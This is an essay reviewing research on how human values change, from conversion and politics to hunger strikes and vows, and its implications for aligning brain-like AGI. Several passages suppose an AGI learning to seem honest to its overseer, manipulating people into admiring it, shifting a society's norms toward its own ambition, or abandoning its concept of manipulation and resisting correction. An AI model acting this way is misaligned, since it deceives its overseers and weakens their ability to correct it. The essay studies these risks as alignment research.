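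A commenter doubted that the difference would be so great. Language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing and from later training on a set of written principles. The commenter also thought that much of what is best in morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and were hardly troubled by it, so their social instincts were not much of a guide. Another reader guessed that Byrnes's own moral judgement, after a day's reflection, would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's.

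Byrnes accepts that today's language models are "basically fine" in this respect, which he credits to their imitation of human text. But he expects the most powerful systems to learn without imitating people. Even if developers keep the imitation, he expects reinforcement learning to increasingly shape the result. He also questions how unfamiliar the test cases are. The internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it, so a model can have a sensible opinion about a weird future by drawing on what people have already said about something similar, whereas an ancient Egyptian would have had no such discussions of the modern world to draw on.

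The example of the Egyptian is a problem for Byrnes too. As the first commenter pointed out, people today would look bad by Egyptian standards because they neglect the worship of Ra. An Egyptian who could think it through might conclude that modern people were right, but modern people would expect him to. So humans may not extend their concepts well either, but only in ways their descendants approve of. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about the illusion wrongly and was still mulling it over.

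Language models are good evidence that a system can apply moral concepts sensibly to new cases without having human drives. They are weaker evidence about a brain-like AGI, which by assumption would not have learned its values by imitation. A correct answer about flourishing also shows that a system can predict human judgements, which it could keep doing after it stopped caring about them.

Some researchers hope to avoid the dispute by finding concepts precise enough that no later discovery could make it unclear how they apply. Byrnes considers this worth trying, but he knows of no concept that is precise in every future an AGI could bring about, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world against other AGIs. People also disagree about how bad a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect philosophical mistakes and a future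 that is good but could have been better. Byrnes leans towards the first view, though he describes his reason as more of a "vibe" than a crisp argument.

### Concepts that might not survive scrutiny

Safety researchers often propose that an AGI should be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them into changing their minds. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that this concept rests on a mistaken picture of people. People intuitively treat a person's will as an uncaused source of action. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, observers trace the act back to Bob's will and conclude that he manipulated her. If she presses it because she wants to, they trace it no further than her. But her wishes also have causes, including her biology, her upbringing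 and whatever anybody said to her that morning.

People can ignore how their answers change what others want because they are poor at predicting one another. Byrnes expects an AGI to become much better at predicting people. When someone asked it a question, it could foresee how each possible answer would change what she wanted, and it would have to give one of them. It would then be hard to distinguish letting her decide from deciding for her, just as no such distinction applies when someone balances a pile of rocks.

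Byrnes looks for a definition that avoids the mistaken picture and finds none he can use. One suggestion is to penalise an AI for any change in people's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. But plain facts can change what a person wants, so the penalty would also discourage the AI from giving honest information (Byrnes has since allowed that he may have overstated this). Another suggestion is to build an AI that has no preference about what people end up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain a difficult subject well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that what people believe affects what they want.

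He takes seriously the reply that confused concepts often do no harm. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, yet he could still plot a course to it for NASA. But his equations would not use that impression. By analogy, an AGI that became expert at predicting people would plan with its accurate model, and its old concept of manipulation would have little influence on what it did. People who learn to influence others are not an encouraging example. They tend to think of themselves as inspiring or advising, and the classic book on the subject is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AGI with some ambition of its own could shift a society's norms towards that ambition year after year and regard this as helpful counsel.

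One commenter argued that a sound concept of corrigibility must exist, though nobody has found it. A general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole would never finish anything, so a working mind must already contain some rule against this. Byrnes replied that the brain is not divided that way. Someone drying a sweater before going out keeps the evening in mind, and therefore doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. The commenter answered that people quite often lose sight of their larger aims. Even if such a rule exists, it would apply between parts of a mind that serve the same final goal. For corrigibility, it would also have to work between an AGI and its supervisors, who might not share a goal.

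Byrnes ends by asking why, if the ordinary idea of manipulation is confused, he should want an AGI to avoid manipulating people, or want to avoid it himself. He jokes that human beings are luckily not good enough at philosophy to go insane. The monastics still feared death after they stopped believing in a lasting self, presumably because the fear had never depended on that belief. A person's dislike of being manipulated, or of manipulating a friend, may likewise persist after they conclude that the concept of manipulation is confused. But an AGI whose only reason to avoid manipulation was the score attached to that concept could lose that reason once it reached the same conclusion.

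## Change through religious conversion and ideology

A person can work through an argument or rethink a concept alone, but a religious convert usually joins a community. Within a few months she may hear new doctrines, make new friends and take up new habits, so it is hard to tell which of these changed her values. The same problem arises when someone adopts an ideology, a shared set of ideas about how society works and how it should be run.

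### What sudden and gradual conversions have in common

Paul, a persecutor of Christians, fell to the ground on the road to Damascus, was blind for several days, and became a leading Christian. Augustine's conversion took much longer, and he struggled with himself throughout. The philosopher John Cottingham, in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change*, thinks this difference in speed matters little. In both kinds of conversion, people feel that their lives have fallen short and that something outside them requires them to change. Someone who only revises her opinion on a few moral questions has no such feeling, and Cottingham would not call her a convert. He also doubts that philosophical arguments about God convert many people.

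Converts come away with a new account of their lives, divided into a before and an after, which makes their reports of their own past unreliable. Cottingham speculates that Paul had been suppressing his pity ever since he was a young man, when he looked after the executioners' coats at the stoning of the martyr Stephen. If so, his conversion released a value he already had, and might not count as a change of values on Ammann's definition. Nobody can check Cottingham's speculation, and many converts also say they found out who they really were.

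People often form new attachments before they convert. Hui, Cheung and colleagues, in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, cite research on immigrants in Taiwan and Houston who became Christians after forming strong ties with church members. Having friends in a religion makes it easier to learn about and join.

Religious practice can also change before belief does. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, used eleven rounds of interviews with a representative panel of about 20,000 Dutch adults, 181 of whom converted to Christianity. As these people approached conversion, they prayed more and went to more services, but their belief in God did not increase. This would be expected if prayer and worship are a form of rehearsal. But the order of events does not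 prove that practice changed anybody's values, because a man who has already decided to join his wife's church would also start attending before he formally belonged to it.

### What changes in a convert

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research on conversion and personality. They concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits, such as how sociable or anxious a person is, but can greatly change someone's goals, identity and sense of what life is for. A shy person who converts will probably still be shy, but may start spending weekends running a food bank.

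Much of the earlier evidence came from converts' memories or from comparisons between believers and non-believers. Christians tend to care more than non-religious people about tradition, security and the welfare of others, but perhaps they already did before they converted. Hui and colleagues tested this by following 455 Chinese people who were not Christians (by which they meant Protestants), starting with interviews before any of them had converted. Within three years, 46 converted. Neither personality nor values at the start predicted who would convert. The only psychological predictor the team reported was the belief that there is exactly one true religion.

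The researchers then compared the converts with 92 people who had been Christians throughout and 92 who had remained non-believers. The converts' personalities had not changed, but several of their values had, and they were less stressed and anxious. This is better evidence for the main conclusion of the 1999 review than the review itself had. But with only 46 converts, the study could easily have missed small differences in personality, both before and after conversion.

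This evidence also suggests how much memory can mislead. Chana Ullman reported in 1982 that 80 per cent of converts to four religions recalled emotional turmoil beforehand, yet in Hui's study depression, anxiety and stress at the start did not predict conversion, though a crisis could have come after the first interview. In another study, converts and their close acquaintances remembered the converts as less stable, agreeable and conscientious before conversion. The Chinese converts showed no such improvement in personality, and the Dutch converts became slightly less agreeable and less emotionally stable around the time they converted. Their well-being did not change. If religious life relieves anxiety, it evidently does not do so in every setting.

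### What remains when faith goes

Leaving a religion tends to be gradual. Among the 450 people in the Dutch panel who left Christianity, beliefs and practices declined before, during and after their departure. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) likewise suggests that beliefs and values start to shift long before someone formally leaves, while any change in personality may take much longer. *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians’ Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness* reports that people who had not been attending church were more likely to give up their faith, as were full-time students and people who cared a lot about power, stimulation and deciding for themselves. Some of those not attending had probably begun to lose interest already.

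People who leave a religion also differ more from one another than converts do. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers who studied faith exit found that some people became less anxious after leaving and others did not. They warned against treating leaving as conversion in reverse.

Former believers keep some of their old outlook. *Religious Residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. On many measures of thought, feeling and behaviour, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups. In the largest of the studies, with 31,464 participants, people who had left religion were still relatively likely to volunteer. Upbringing could explain part of this, since someone who was once religious probably grew up among people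 who valued volunteering.

The residue supports Wei Dai's view that people who lose their belief in God keep most of their values. Cottingham quotes the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost a strong faith at about eighteen and felt liberated. Comte-Sponville no longer believes in absolute moral demands, but he still would not rob or murder anyone, because doing so would be unworthy of the person he is and wishes to be. His reason for behaving well is now his self-image rather than God, but his behaviour seems to have stayed much the same, so an observer who saw only his behaviour would not have noticed the change.

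### Assigning religious teaching at random

People choose to convert, so even careful panel studies cannot show how religious teaching affects someone who would not have looked for it. In *Randomizing Religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) came closer with an experiment among 6,276 very poor households in the Philippines, a mostly Catholic country. They worked with a Protestant charity that ran a 15-week course. Communities were randomly assigned to receive lessons on Christian values and theology, lessons on health and earning a living, both, or neither.

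Six months after the course ended, people who had been offered the religious lessons were more religious than those who had not, and their households earned about 9 per cent more. But they did not consume noticeably more or feel more satisfied with their lives, and they ranked themselves lower relative to their neighbours than before. After thirty months, the two groups no longer differed in how intensely religious they were, but people who had received the lessons were still less likely to call themselves Catholic.

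Fifteen weeks of teaching made some people more devout for a while and had a smaller but longer-lasting effect on which church they identified with. The change in affiliation may have lasted longer because a new affiliation can bring a new congregation. The experiment mainly measured religiosity and economic circumstances, so it provides little evidence about whether people became kinder or more honest. It also tested doctrine, a teacher and regular meetings together.

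### Four years at Bennington

In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb had a better opportunity to study the influence of other people while teaching at Bennington College, a small, new women's college in Vermont. Most students came from prosperous, conservative families, while most of their teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal or were to the left of it. Before the 1936 presidential election, 62 per cent of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, 29 per cent favoured Roosevelt, and 9 per cent favoured the Socialist or Communist candidate. Among third- and fourth-year students, 15 per cent favoured Landon, 54 per cent Roosevelt, and 30 per cent the Socialist or Communist candidate.

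These students all had access to much the same lectures and arguments, but they did not all change. Newcomb asked them which classmates were most worthy of representing the college, and the women chosen most often tended to be the least conservative. Those who kept their parents' politics were often particularly close to their families or took little part in college life. This pattern suggests that a student's politics depended partly on whose good opinion she wanted, but it is only a correlation. A student who already found the New Deal convincing may have found it easier to make friends at Bennington.

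Most of the women had kept their new politics when Newcomb and his colleagues found them again in the early 1960s. About 60 per cent had voted for John F. Kennedy in 1960, roughly twice the share among comparable women. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb report in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) that about three-quarters preferred the Democrat Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan in 1984, nearly half a century after the original study. Newcomb noticed that women who stayed liberal had usually found husbands and friends who agreed with them.

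Many of the women seem to have used their new values to choose whose approval they would live with, whereas a simple view of social influence predicts that they would drift back once they left the college and lost its approval. A value that began as imitation could then have become self-sustaining, even if the women later forgot every argument they heard in 1936. Some of the apparent stability may also be due to the women's age at the time, because people who form their politics in early adulthood tend to keep them anyway.

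### Ten minutes at the door

At Bennington, influence lasted for years and came from people the students knew well. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested a single conversation of about ten minutes with a stranger. In Miami, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters. They talked about recycling with a randomly chosen group. They asked the other voters to recall a time when people had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

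Voters who had this conversation felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale, and the difference was still there three months later. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them opposing arguments. The effect was similar whether or not the canvasser was transgender. The follow-up surveys did not mention the visit, so voters had less reason to give answers that would please the canvasser.

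The canvassers in Miami did not give voters continuing approval, so the effect there does not need an admired group to sustain it. But the experiment does not show that argument caused the effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman compared two kinds of conversation about unauthorised immigrants. When canvassers only presented arguments, voters' attitudes did not change. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes improved for at least four months, though only by 0.08 standard deviations, far less than in Miami.

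The students who ate less meat after a class show that argument can have some effect. In these door-to-door conversations, however, it seems to have worked only when combined with a voter's own memories. In Byrnes's model, when a voter remembers being mocked at school, the thought of a stranger's humiliation takes on some of the valence of his own. He has learned hardly any new facts about transgender people or immigrants. Conversion could work in a similar way when a believer tells a story that resembles the convert's life.

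### Sympathy and approval as innate drives

Byrnes proposes two innate drives that could explain much of this. Sympathy Reward (*Social drives 1*, 2025) makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when the friend seems to be suffering. Approval Reward (*Social drives 2*, 2025) is the special case in which the friend is thinking about that person. A woman who sees her friend delighted with a novel gets Sympathy Reward. If the friend is delighted with her for recommending it, she gets Approval Reward.

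Byrnes attributes both rewards to one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit responds more strongly to people someone regards as friends, and still more strongly to those who seem important, so he uses the phrase "friends and idols". A thirteen-year-old cares a great deal about what seventeen-year-olds think of her and hardly at all about what forty-year-olds think. In his view, someone who believes she is rebelling against all norms is almost certainly following the norms of people she admires elsewhere, perhaps in films or in history.

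These rewards do not require anyone else to be present. A man feels pleased when he realises, an hour later, that his boss's odd remark was a compliment. Byrnes suspects that people exploit this perhaps 10,000 times a day by thinking about how others see them. Pride is the small reward they get each time. In the bacon example, rehearsing an argument brought no reward unless the woman felt compassion for pigs. If she also imagines her vegetarian friends approving of her, each rehearsal rewards her for thinking of herself as someone who doesn't eat meat.

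Over time, approval also affects which desires a person regards as her own. Suppose a woman enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If the people she admires think highly of walking and find reading embarrassing, she will probably describe walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit she gives in to. Among bookish friends she would say the opposite. Byrnes thinks this division also influences what she uses willpower for and how she would change herself if she could. If he is right, a convert's new friends affect her desires and also which desires she wants to have.

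He adds that desires fade unless they keep predicting reward. This would explain why Filipino villagers became less intensely religious after the course ended, while Bennington graduates who married liberals stayed liberal. It might also explain part of the religious residue. A former believer has a reason to keep volunteering because her secular friends generally approve of it, but they are unlikely to praise her for praying. Researchers could test whether the religious habits and values that former believers keep are mostly those that non-believers also admire.

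The neuroscience behind this is speculative. Byrnes writes that nobody has yet identified the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. One reader objected that wanting approval explains why people follow norms but not why they first began to punish others for breaking them. Byrnes replied that people become angry at anyone who gets in their way, for reasons unrelated to norms. On his account, everyone then learns that anger at an act is a sign of caring about it, and so can use anger to impress somebody who cares about the same thing.

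Other researchers agree that approval matters but don't share his account of the brain. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so spread norms from person to person. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the standard theory that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and offers an explanation from cultural evolution instead. Approval Reward is not specific to rules, so she and Byrnes could both be partly right. But the more of their norm-following people learn from culture, the less a programmer could count on reproducing it by copying one innate drive.

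### How Bob comes to be proud of knowing about wine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In one, the person-first pathway, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. He learns about wine too, enjoys their approval or the thought of it, and makes this knowledge part of his self-image.

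On the desire-first pathway, Bob loves drinking wine. When he meets someone who talks about it with enthusiasm, his excitement about the wine turns into admiration for the person. He then feels proud of his own knowledge, because the people he now admires would approve of it. Byrnes suggests that there may also be more direct "cross-talk" between Bob's own pleasure and his thoughts about other people, but he is still unsure of the details. He regards the two pathways as ends of a spectrum.

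The difference between the pathways affects whether a value is likely to drift when a person's social circle changes. If Bob took up wine because of his friends and then moves to a town where everyone admires marathon runners, his interest in wine should fade. If he loved wine from the start, he will probably look for other wine lovers there. Many of the Bennington women seem to have started on the person-first pathway, but they later chose friends and husbands as someone on the desire-first pathway would.

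Byrnes prefers the desire-first pathway for an AGI. Any capable agent will want to understand things, if only because understanding helps it get whatever else it wants. Byrnes thinks an innate dislike of confusion can also grow into pride in being honest and clear with others, and he believes this happened to him. He concedes that the plan may appeal to him partly because it is familiar. A love of understanding could also lead an AGI to admire brilliant people who were clear-headed and cruel.

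### How approval can narrow the circle

Byrnes lists five ways a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering. He may not be paying attention, or he may look at the other person without thinking of her as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity. He may regard her as an enemy, in which case her suffering can even please him, or as unimportant. Or he may believe that she is doing fine. Since this sympathy is unpleasant, people have a motive to bring about one of these conditions, and looking away is usually the easiest way to do so.

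Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering. He explains this partly through Approval Reward, since people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate when their friends admire compassion. Approval can therefore lead a person to sympathise with more beings. The woman with the bees might have cared less about the nest if all her friends had found her concern absurd.

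In a group that admires toughness or hatred, the same drive would have the opposite effect. In his reply about punishment, Byrnes imagines that Carol admires Doris, who cares strongly about some norm that Ella has broken. If Carol gets angry with Ella, Doris will see that Carol is on her side, so the idea of being angry appeals to Carol, and she may work herself up until she is angry. Carol then sees Ella as an enemy and no longer minds seeing her suffer. Experiments in social psychology offer some support for this last step. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues conclude in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human. The whole sequence, from admiring a person to losing sympathy for her opponents, is still Byrnes's hypothesis.

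A group can do this without changing its members' moral principles. Carol can still believe that one should never be cruel to people, while her anger stops her from seeing what happens to Ella as cruelty. Other members may make great sacrifices for the cause and be very kind to one another. Someone who tested members on their general principles, or watched how they treated their friends, might find nothing wrong.

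Byrnes suggests leaving the two hostile drives out of an AGI, so that nobody could count as its enemy. That would close one of the five routes. The AGI could still fail to notice someone, regard her as unimportant or persuade itself that she was well. It would have a motive to do so if its reward function included Sympathy Reward and helping her was difficult.

### Whose approval would steer a machine

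Byrnes thinks the programmers of a brain-like AGI could decide whom it admires, which parents cannot do for their teenage children. Software that recognises faces in video could trigger Approval Reward only in response to particular people. Suppose the programmers choose a thoroughly decent man called Hugh. The AGI would learn from occasions when Hugh showed approval. It may have been honest on many of them, but his approval is the only thing they all share. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn how to look good to Hugh. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across.

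If the programmers chose badly, the AGI could become proud of the wrong things. Executives who praised it only for beating competitors might produce an AGI that regarded ruthlessness as part of its character. Even a good choice might not last. Byrnes observes that people sometimes drop friends who disapprove of their interests, and that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because they enjoy flattery and partly because others are inclined to flatter them. An AGI with influence over who worked with it could do the same without deciding to. Byrnes also raises the possibility that a sufficiently powerful AGI might instead manipulate people into admiring it.

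He hopes that pride can survive without an audience, because people are sometimes motivated by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can gain power over a cartoon character's opinions. He also gives a counterargument, that people tend to behave erratically or badly when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, so pride may need occasional contact with real people who could disapprove. He concludes that pride in one's own virtues can survive even an extreme imbalance of power, but whether it does depends on how the agent's motives are set up.

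Copies of the AGI could make the problem worse if it came to regard them as friends. If 100 copies each wanted the others' approval, each would move towards the group's average opinion. This would keep them close together, but it wouldn't stop the average from drifting. With the invented figures used earlier for a random walk, a single copy on its own would typically be 5 units from its starting point after 25 years. If the copies were influenced independently, most of the influences would cancel out, and the group's average would typically have moved only 0.5 units. If every influence reached all the copies alike, as when one copy found a persuasive argument and sent it to the rest, the average would move as far as a single copy would on its own, and each copy would see that the other 99 agreed with it.

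The Bennington students also lived among people who agreed with one another, but they kept in touch with their parents and later lived in a country with many Republicans. If the copies also cared about the approval of people outside their group, their average opinion would move back towards those people's opinions. This effect would be weaker if the copies talked mostly to each other, and absent if they changed the outsiders' opinions first.

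## Values that oppose innate drives

Some people starve themselves for a cause, and many more give up sex for life. The wish for approval could plausibly lead someone to change her vote or her church, but it is less obvious how a learned value could override hunger, sexual desire or the fear of death. If Byrnes is right that every desire comes directly or indirectly from innate drives, some innate drive must be helping these people resist their other drives, or must have helped them in the past.

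### Ten deaths in the Maze

In 1976 the British government began treating newly convicted paramilitaries in Northern Ireland as ordinary criminals. Republican prisoners in the Maze prison, near Belfast, protested for years. Their demands included wearing their own clothes and doing no prison work. On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands stopped eating, and more men joined him at intervals. In April voters elected him to Parliament. He died on 5 May, after 66 days without food. Nine others died by the end of August, after 46 to 73 days. The strike ended on 3 October, after families began authorising treatment for men who had lost consciousness.

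An agent that maximised its total future reward would be unlikely to starve itself to death on hunger strike, but people in Byrnes's model act on the valence a plan has now. Refusing a meal can have positive valence for a man who thinks of his comrades as he does it, and he will never experience being dead, which might have corrected him. People who fast for weeks also commonly report that hunger pangs ease after the first few days, so the later struggle is probably more with sickness and fear than with appetite.

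The strikers had plenty of approval to sustain them. Irish republicans had honoured hunger strikers for decades, and more than 30,000 people voted for Sands. After he died, the remaining strikers might have felt that giving up would betray a dead friend. The men had also volunteered from among hundreds of protesting prisoners, so most of the prisoners who didn't volunteer might not have lasted a week.

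Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, considers it "extremely hard and rare" for people to choose against their homeostatic drives, which keep the body supplied and in balance. He thinks people are much less reliable about morality and empathy because the hypothalamus has no comparable drives for them. He and Byrnes agree that social standing is rewarding in itself, as food is to a hungry man, but they disagree about how much this explains. Millidge thinks that once people's basic needs are met, they act largely on ideas of what they should do, learned from their culture and only loosely tied to any drive. On Byrnes's view, the strike set some innate drives against others, while on Millidge's, a learned idea may explain more of the behavior.

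### Payment and independence

One explanation is that a learned value overrides an innate drive only while another innate drive rewards the person for acting on that value. The reward could be pride, approval, or relief when someone else's suffering ends.

In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can outlive the needs they grew from, which he called functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a man learns to love the sea while earning his living as a sailor. He later becomes a wealthy banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea.

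A sceptic could reply that the banker has new rewards. Perhaps the sea reminds him of his youth, or his colleagues enjoy his stories. His longing would then be independent of the need to earn a living, but not of reward in general. Allport's examples mostly establish this weaker kind of independence, which Byrnes can accept. Byrnes has said that, through social drives and the situations he happened to be in, he learned that it is good to act with integrity. He now has some motivation to do so even when he is sure nobody will find out, though he adds that it isn't always enough.

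Byrnes's model also suggests why the longing might last without any reward. Desires fade when they stop predicting reward, as when a mouse loses interest in the smell of cheese (his example in the discussion under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*). But this process, which psychologists call extinction, requires disappointing experiences. The banker never tests his desire by going back to sea, so it could survive for decades. A celibate monk can't avoid testing his vow.

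The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | Another drive keeps paying | The value is independent of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Other people withdraw their approval | The value weakens unless a different reward replaces the approval | The value stays about as strong |
| The person is alone | The value lasts while she can imagine an audience or feel compassion | The value lasts without either |
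| Years pass | The value lasts only where her circumstances keep rewarding it | The value lasts even where they don't |

Approval from an imagined audience is hard to rule out as the reward for acting against an innate drive. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is strongest when two people are attending to each other, but generalises to other situations. A hermit may therefore still be trying to please somebody. If defenders of this explanation can always postulate an imagined audience, no amount of solitude could count against it.

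The case of Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer, illustrates the difficulty. He refused to fight for Nazi Germany, although he had a wife and young daughters and his bishop and many of his neighbours urged him to comply. The authorities executed him in August 1943. His refusal did not weaken even after he had lost most of the approval available to him. But he was a devout Catholic who expected God to judge him, and in prison he took comfort from learning that a priest had refused before him. The approval of God and of one stranger may have been enough to sustain his refusal, but he might also have refused without it.

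### Values that money makes worse

Some psychologists and anthropologists study people's readiness to die for a group in terms of sacred values. These are commitments that people refuse to trade for material gain, such as a claim to a holy city.

In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments with more than 1,800 Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants reacted to hypothetical peace deals that required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the right of refugees to return. Adding a material benefit, such as money for their side, increased anger and support for violence among participants who regarded the issue as sacred. Both decreased when the other side made a symbolic concession, also giving up something it held sacred.

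This is hard to explain with a simple model in which money adds to a plan's score and a concession subtracts from it. The weighted sum in the bacon example would need an extra term for a thought that the money brings to mind, such as "selling out my people". That is plausible, since a woman whose friends would despise her for accepting a bribe has good reason to feel worse when someone offers one. It also fits the payment explanation, with her standing in the group as the payment. But the participants were judging hypothetical deals, and some may have exaggerated their outrage in front of an interviewer.

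A 2019 brain imaging study by Nafees Hamid, Clara Pretus, Atran and colleagues adds a little to this. The participants were 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a militant Islamist group. They lay in a scanner and rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. When the values were sacred to them, they showed less activity in parts of the brain that earlier research had linked to weighing downsides, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. They then saw ratings that supposedly came from their peers. An overlapping part of the prefrontal cortex was active when the peers disagreed about sacred values, and more so in men who were more open to their peers' influence.

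The lower activity could mean that the men had a strong stored reaction to sacred values and did not work out the consequences afresh. It would fit equally well if they had answered these questions many times before and found them easy. The region is involved in many tasks, so its activity can't show which explanation is right. The effect of peers is more relevant to drift, because it suggests that even a commitment money cannot shift may respond to friends' opinions.

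Pretus, Hamid and colleagues had earlier studied 38 young men of Moroccan origin in the same city, whom they considered vulnerable to recruitment by extremists. The men played a computer game in which players with Spanish names passed a ball around but soon stopped passing it to some of the men. After a few minutes of exclusion, these men became more willing to fight and die for values that had not been sacred to them, and their brain activity when considering those values became more like their activity for sacred ones. Both scanner studies had so few participants, though, that their results may well not replicate.

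Field studies have included people who were actually risking their lives. Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues interviewed fighters on the front line against Islamic State in Iraq, and reported in 2017 that the most committed put their sacred values before their families. If relatives are normally among the people whose welfare and approval matter most, this seems to count against the idea that social rewards sustain such values. But fighters also depend on one another for their lives, and a fighter's unit may have become more important to him than his relatives. The sample was small and excluded everyone who had deserted or never enlisted.

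### Keeping a vow for life

Lifelong celibacy offers better evidence than hunger strikes about what happens over time when a value opposes an innate drive. It is far more common, and a monk or nun may have to resist sexual desire for fifty years, whereas a hunger striker has to hold out for weeks.

Taking a religious vow is easier than keeping it. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about people who intend to study Swahili but don't, because they find the thought of studying rewarding but not the studying itself. A novice likewise gets pride and admiration from the idea of a holy life before she has had to live it. Religious orders seem designed to help her keep the vow. They surround her with people who have taken the same vow, fill her day with prayer and work, and limit her opportunities to break it.

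Even so, many priests leave. The Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* reported in 2007 that about 69,000 Catholic priests left the ministry between 1964 and 2004, and that around 11,000 later returned. The church had roughly 400,000 priests at any one time. Departures were especially common in the late 1960s and 1970s, after the Second Vatican Council had changed the church's view of itself and when leaving brought less disgrace. Sexual desire had presumably not grown stronger in those years, but the meaning of the vow and other people's reaction to breaking it had changed, and the payment explanation would predict more departures as a result. However, new doctrines could also have changed what priests sincerely believed God wanted.

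The sociologist Dean Hoge studied American priests who had resigned soon after ordination and reported in 2002 that they had generally felt lonely or unappreciated. These feelings alone did not usually make a man leave. He typically also fell in love, came to reject celibacy, or became disillusioned with the church. It looks as though the men no longer received enough approval to sustain their commitment, and another drive then overrode it. But Hoge relied on accounts that a small number of men gave after leaving, when they had reason to describe the priesthood as cold.

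A man can stay in the priesthood without keeping his vow of celibacy. Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former monk, estimated in 1990 that only about half of American priests were practising celibacy at any given time. He drew on his own interviews, many of them with people in therapy, so the true figure could be quite different. People who find sexual abstinence easy are also more likely to choose a celibate life, so for some of them the vow may hardly oppose an innate drive.

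### Lapses among vegetarians and altruists

Most people who make a demanding moral commitment don't have an institution like a monastery to help them keep it. In 2014 the research organisation Faunalytics published a survey of more than 11,000 American adults. About 2 per cent were vegetarian or vegan, and 10 per cent had been but had stopped. So about five in six of those who had ever adopted such a diet had given it up. About a third of those who quit did so within three months, and just over half within a year. Many of them disliked sticking out from the crowd, and most had little contact with other vegetarians.

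That failure rate is much higher than the meat-ethics class might lead us to expect, but many of these people had changed their diet for their health. If someone gave up meat to lower her cholesterol and then goes back to chicken, her relapse mostly reflects the pull of the old habit, not the loss of a moral value. The survey also relied on memory, and people who tried the diet briefly may have forgotten doing so.

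Joey Savoie and Peter Hurford have estimated how many people leave effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Savoie counted how many of the people he knew in the movement were still involved, and Hurford looked at the movement's surveys. Their work suggests that about 40 to 50 per cent of members drop out within five years, which would be 10 to 13 per cent a year if the rate were constant.

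Fifteen of the eighteen members interviewed said that losing their connection with the community in some way would lead them to stop being effective altruists. Twelve said competing values, such as family or comfort, might lead them or others to withdraw. Three felt they had already drifted. One blamed conflict with other members, another burnout, and the third both burnout and a move away from a city with an active group. These answers favour the payment explanation, although they are mostly predictions. The interviewees were also unusually involved, since people who had left rarely agreed to an interview. Leaving the movement is also different from ceasing to care, since a former member may still give to charity, or may care as much as ever but have less time.

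Researchers often find that people are most likely to abandon such commitments in the early months. Values may strengthen with practice, as Allport's idea would suggest, but selection alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose (to use invented numbers) that of 100 new vegetarians, 50 have a 50 per cent chance of giving up each year and the other 50 have a 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 27.5 per cent of the group would be expected to lapse. In the fifth, only about 8 per cent of those remaining would, because most of the less committed people would already have quit, even though nobody's commitment had grown stronger. To find out whether values strengthen, researchers would have to measure people's commitment at the start and follow all of them, including those who quit.

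Byrnes points out that adults who become depressed can lose the desire to do things they have enjoyed since childhood. If years of enjoyment had made these desires independent of reward, they should have survived the depression. Their loss fits his claim in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people generally keep learning from reward throughout their lives.

Depression probably shows that many learned desires depend on a working reward system. It is less clear that depression removes moral values. Excessive guilt is a standard symptom, and a depressed woman who has lost the motivation to visit her mother may still believe she should and condemn herself every day for not going. Depression also disrupts sleep and reduces energy and concentration, so a person may give up an activity because it has become too hard rather than because she has unlearned the desire for it.

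The evidence on persistence fits the view that values depend on continuing reward better than the view that they become completely independent of it. Commitments tend to lapse when people lose the company of others who share them. Allport's weaker claim still holds, because the reward that sustains a value at fifty may differ from the one that created it at twenty.

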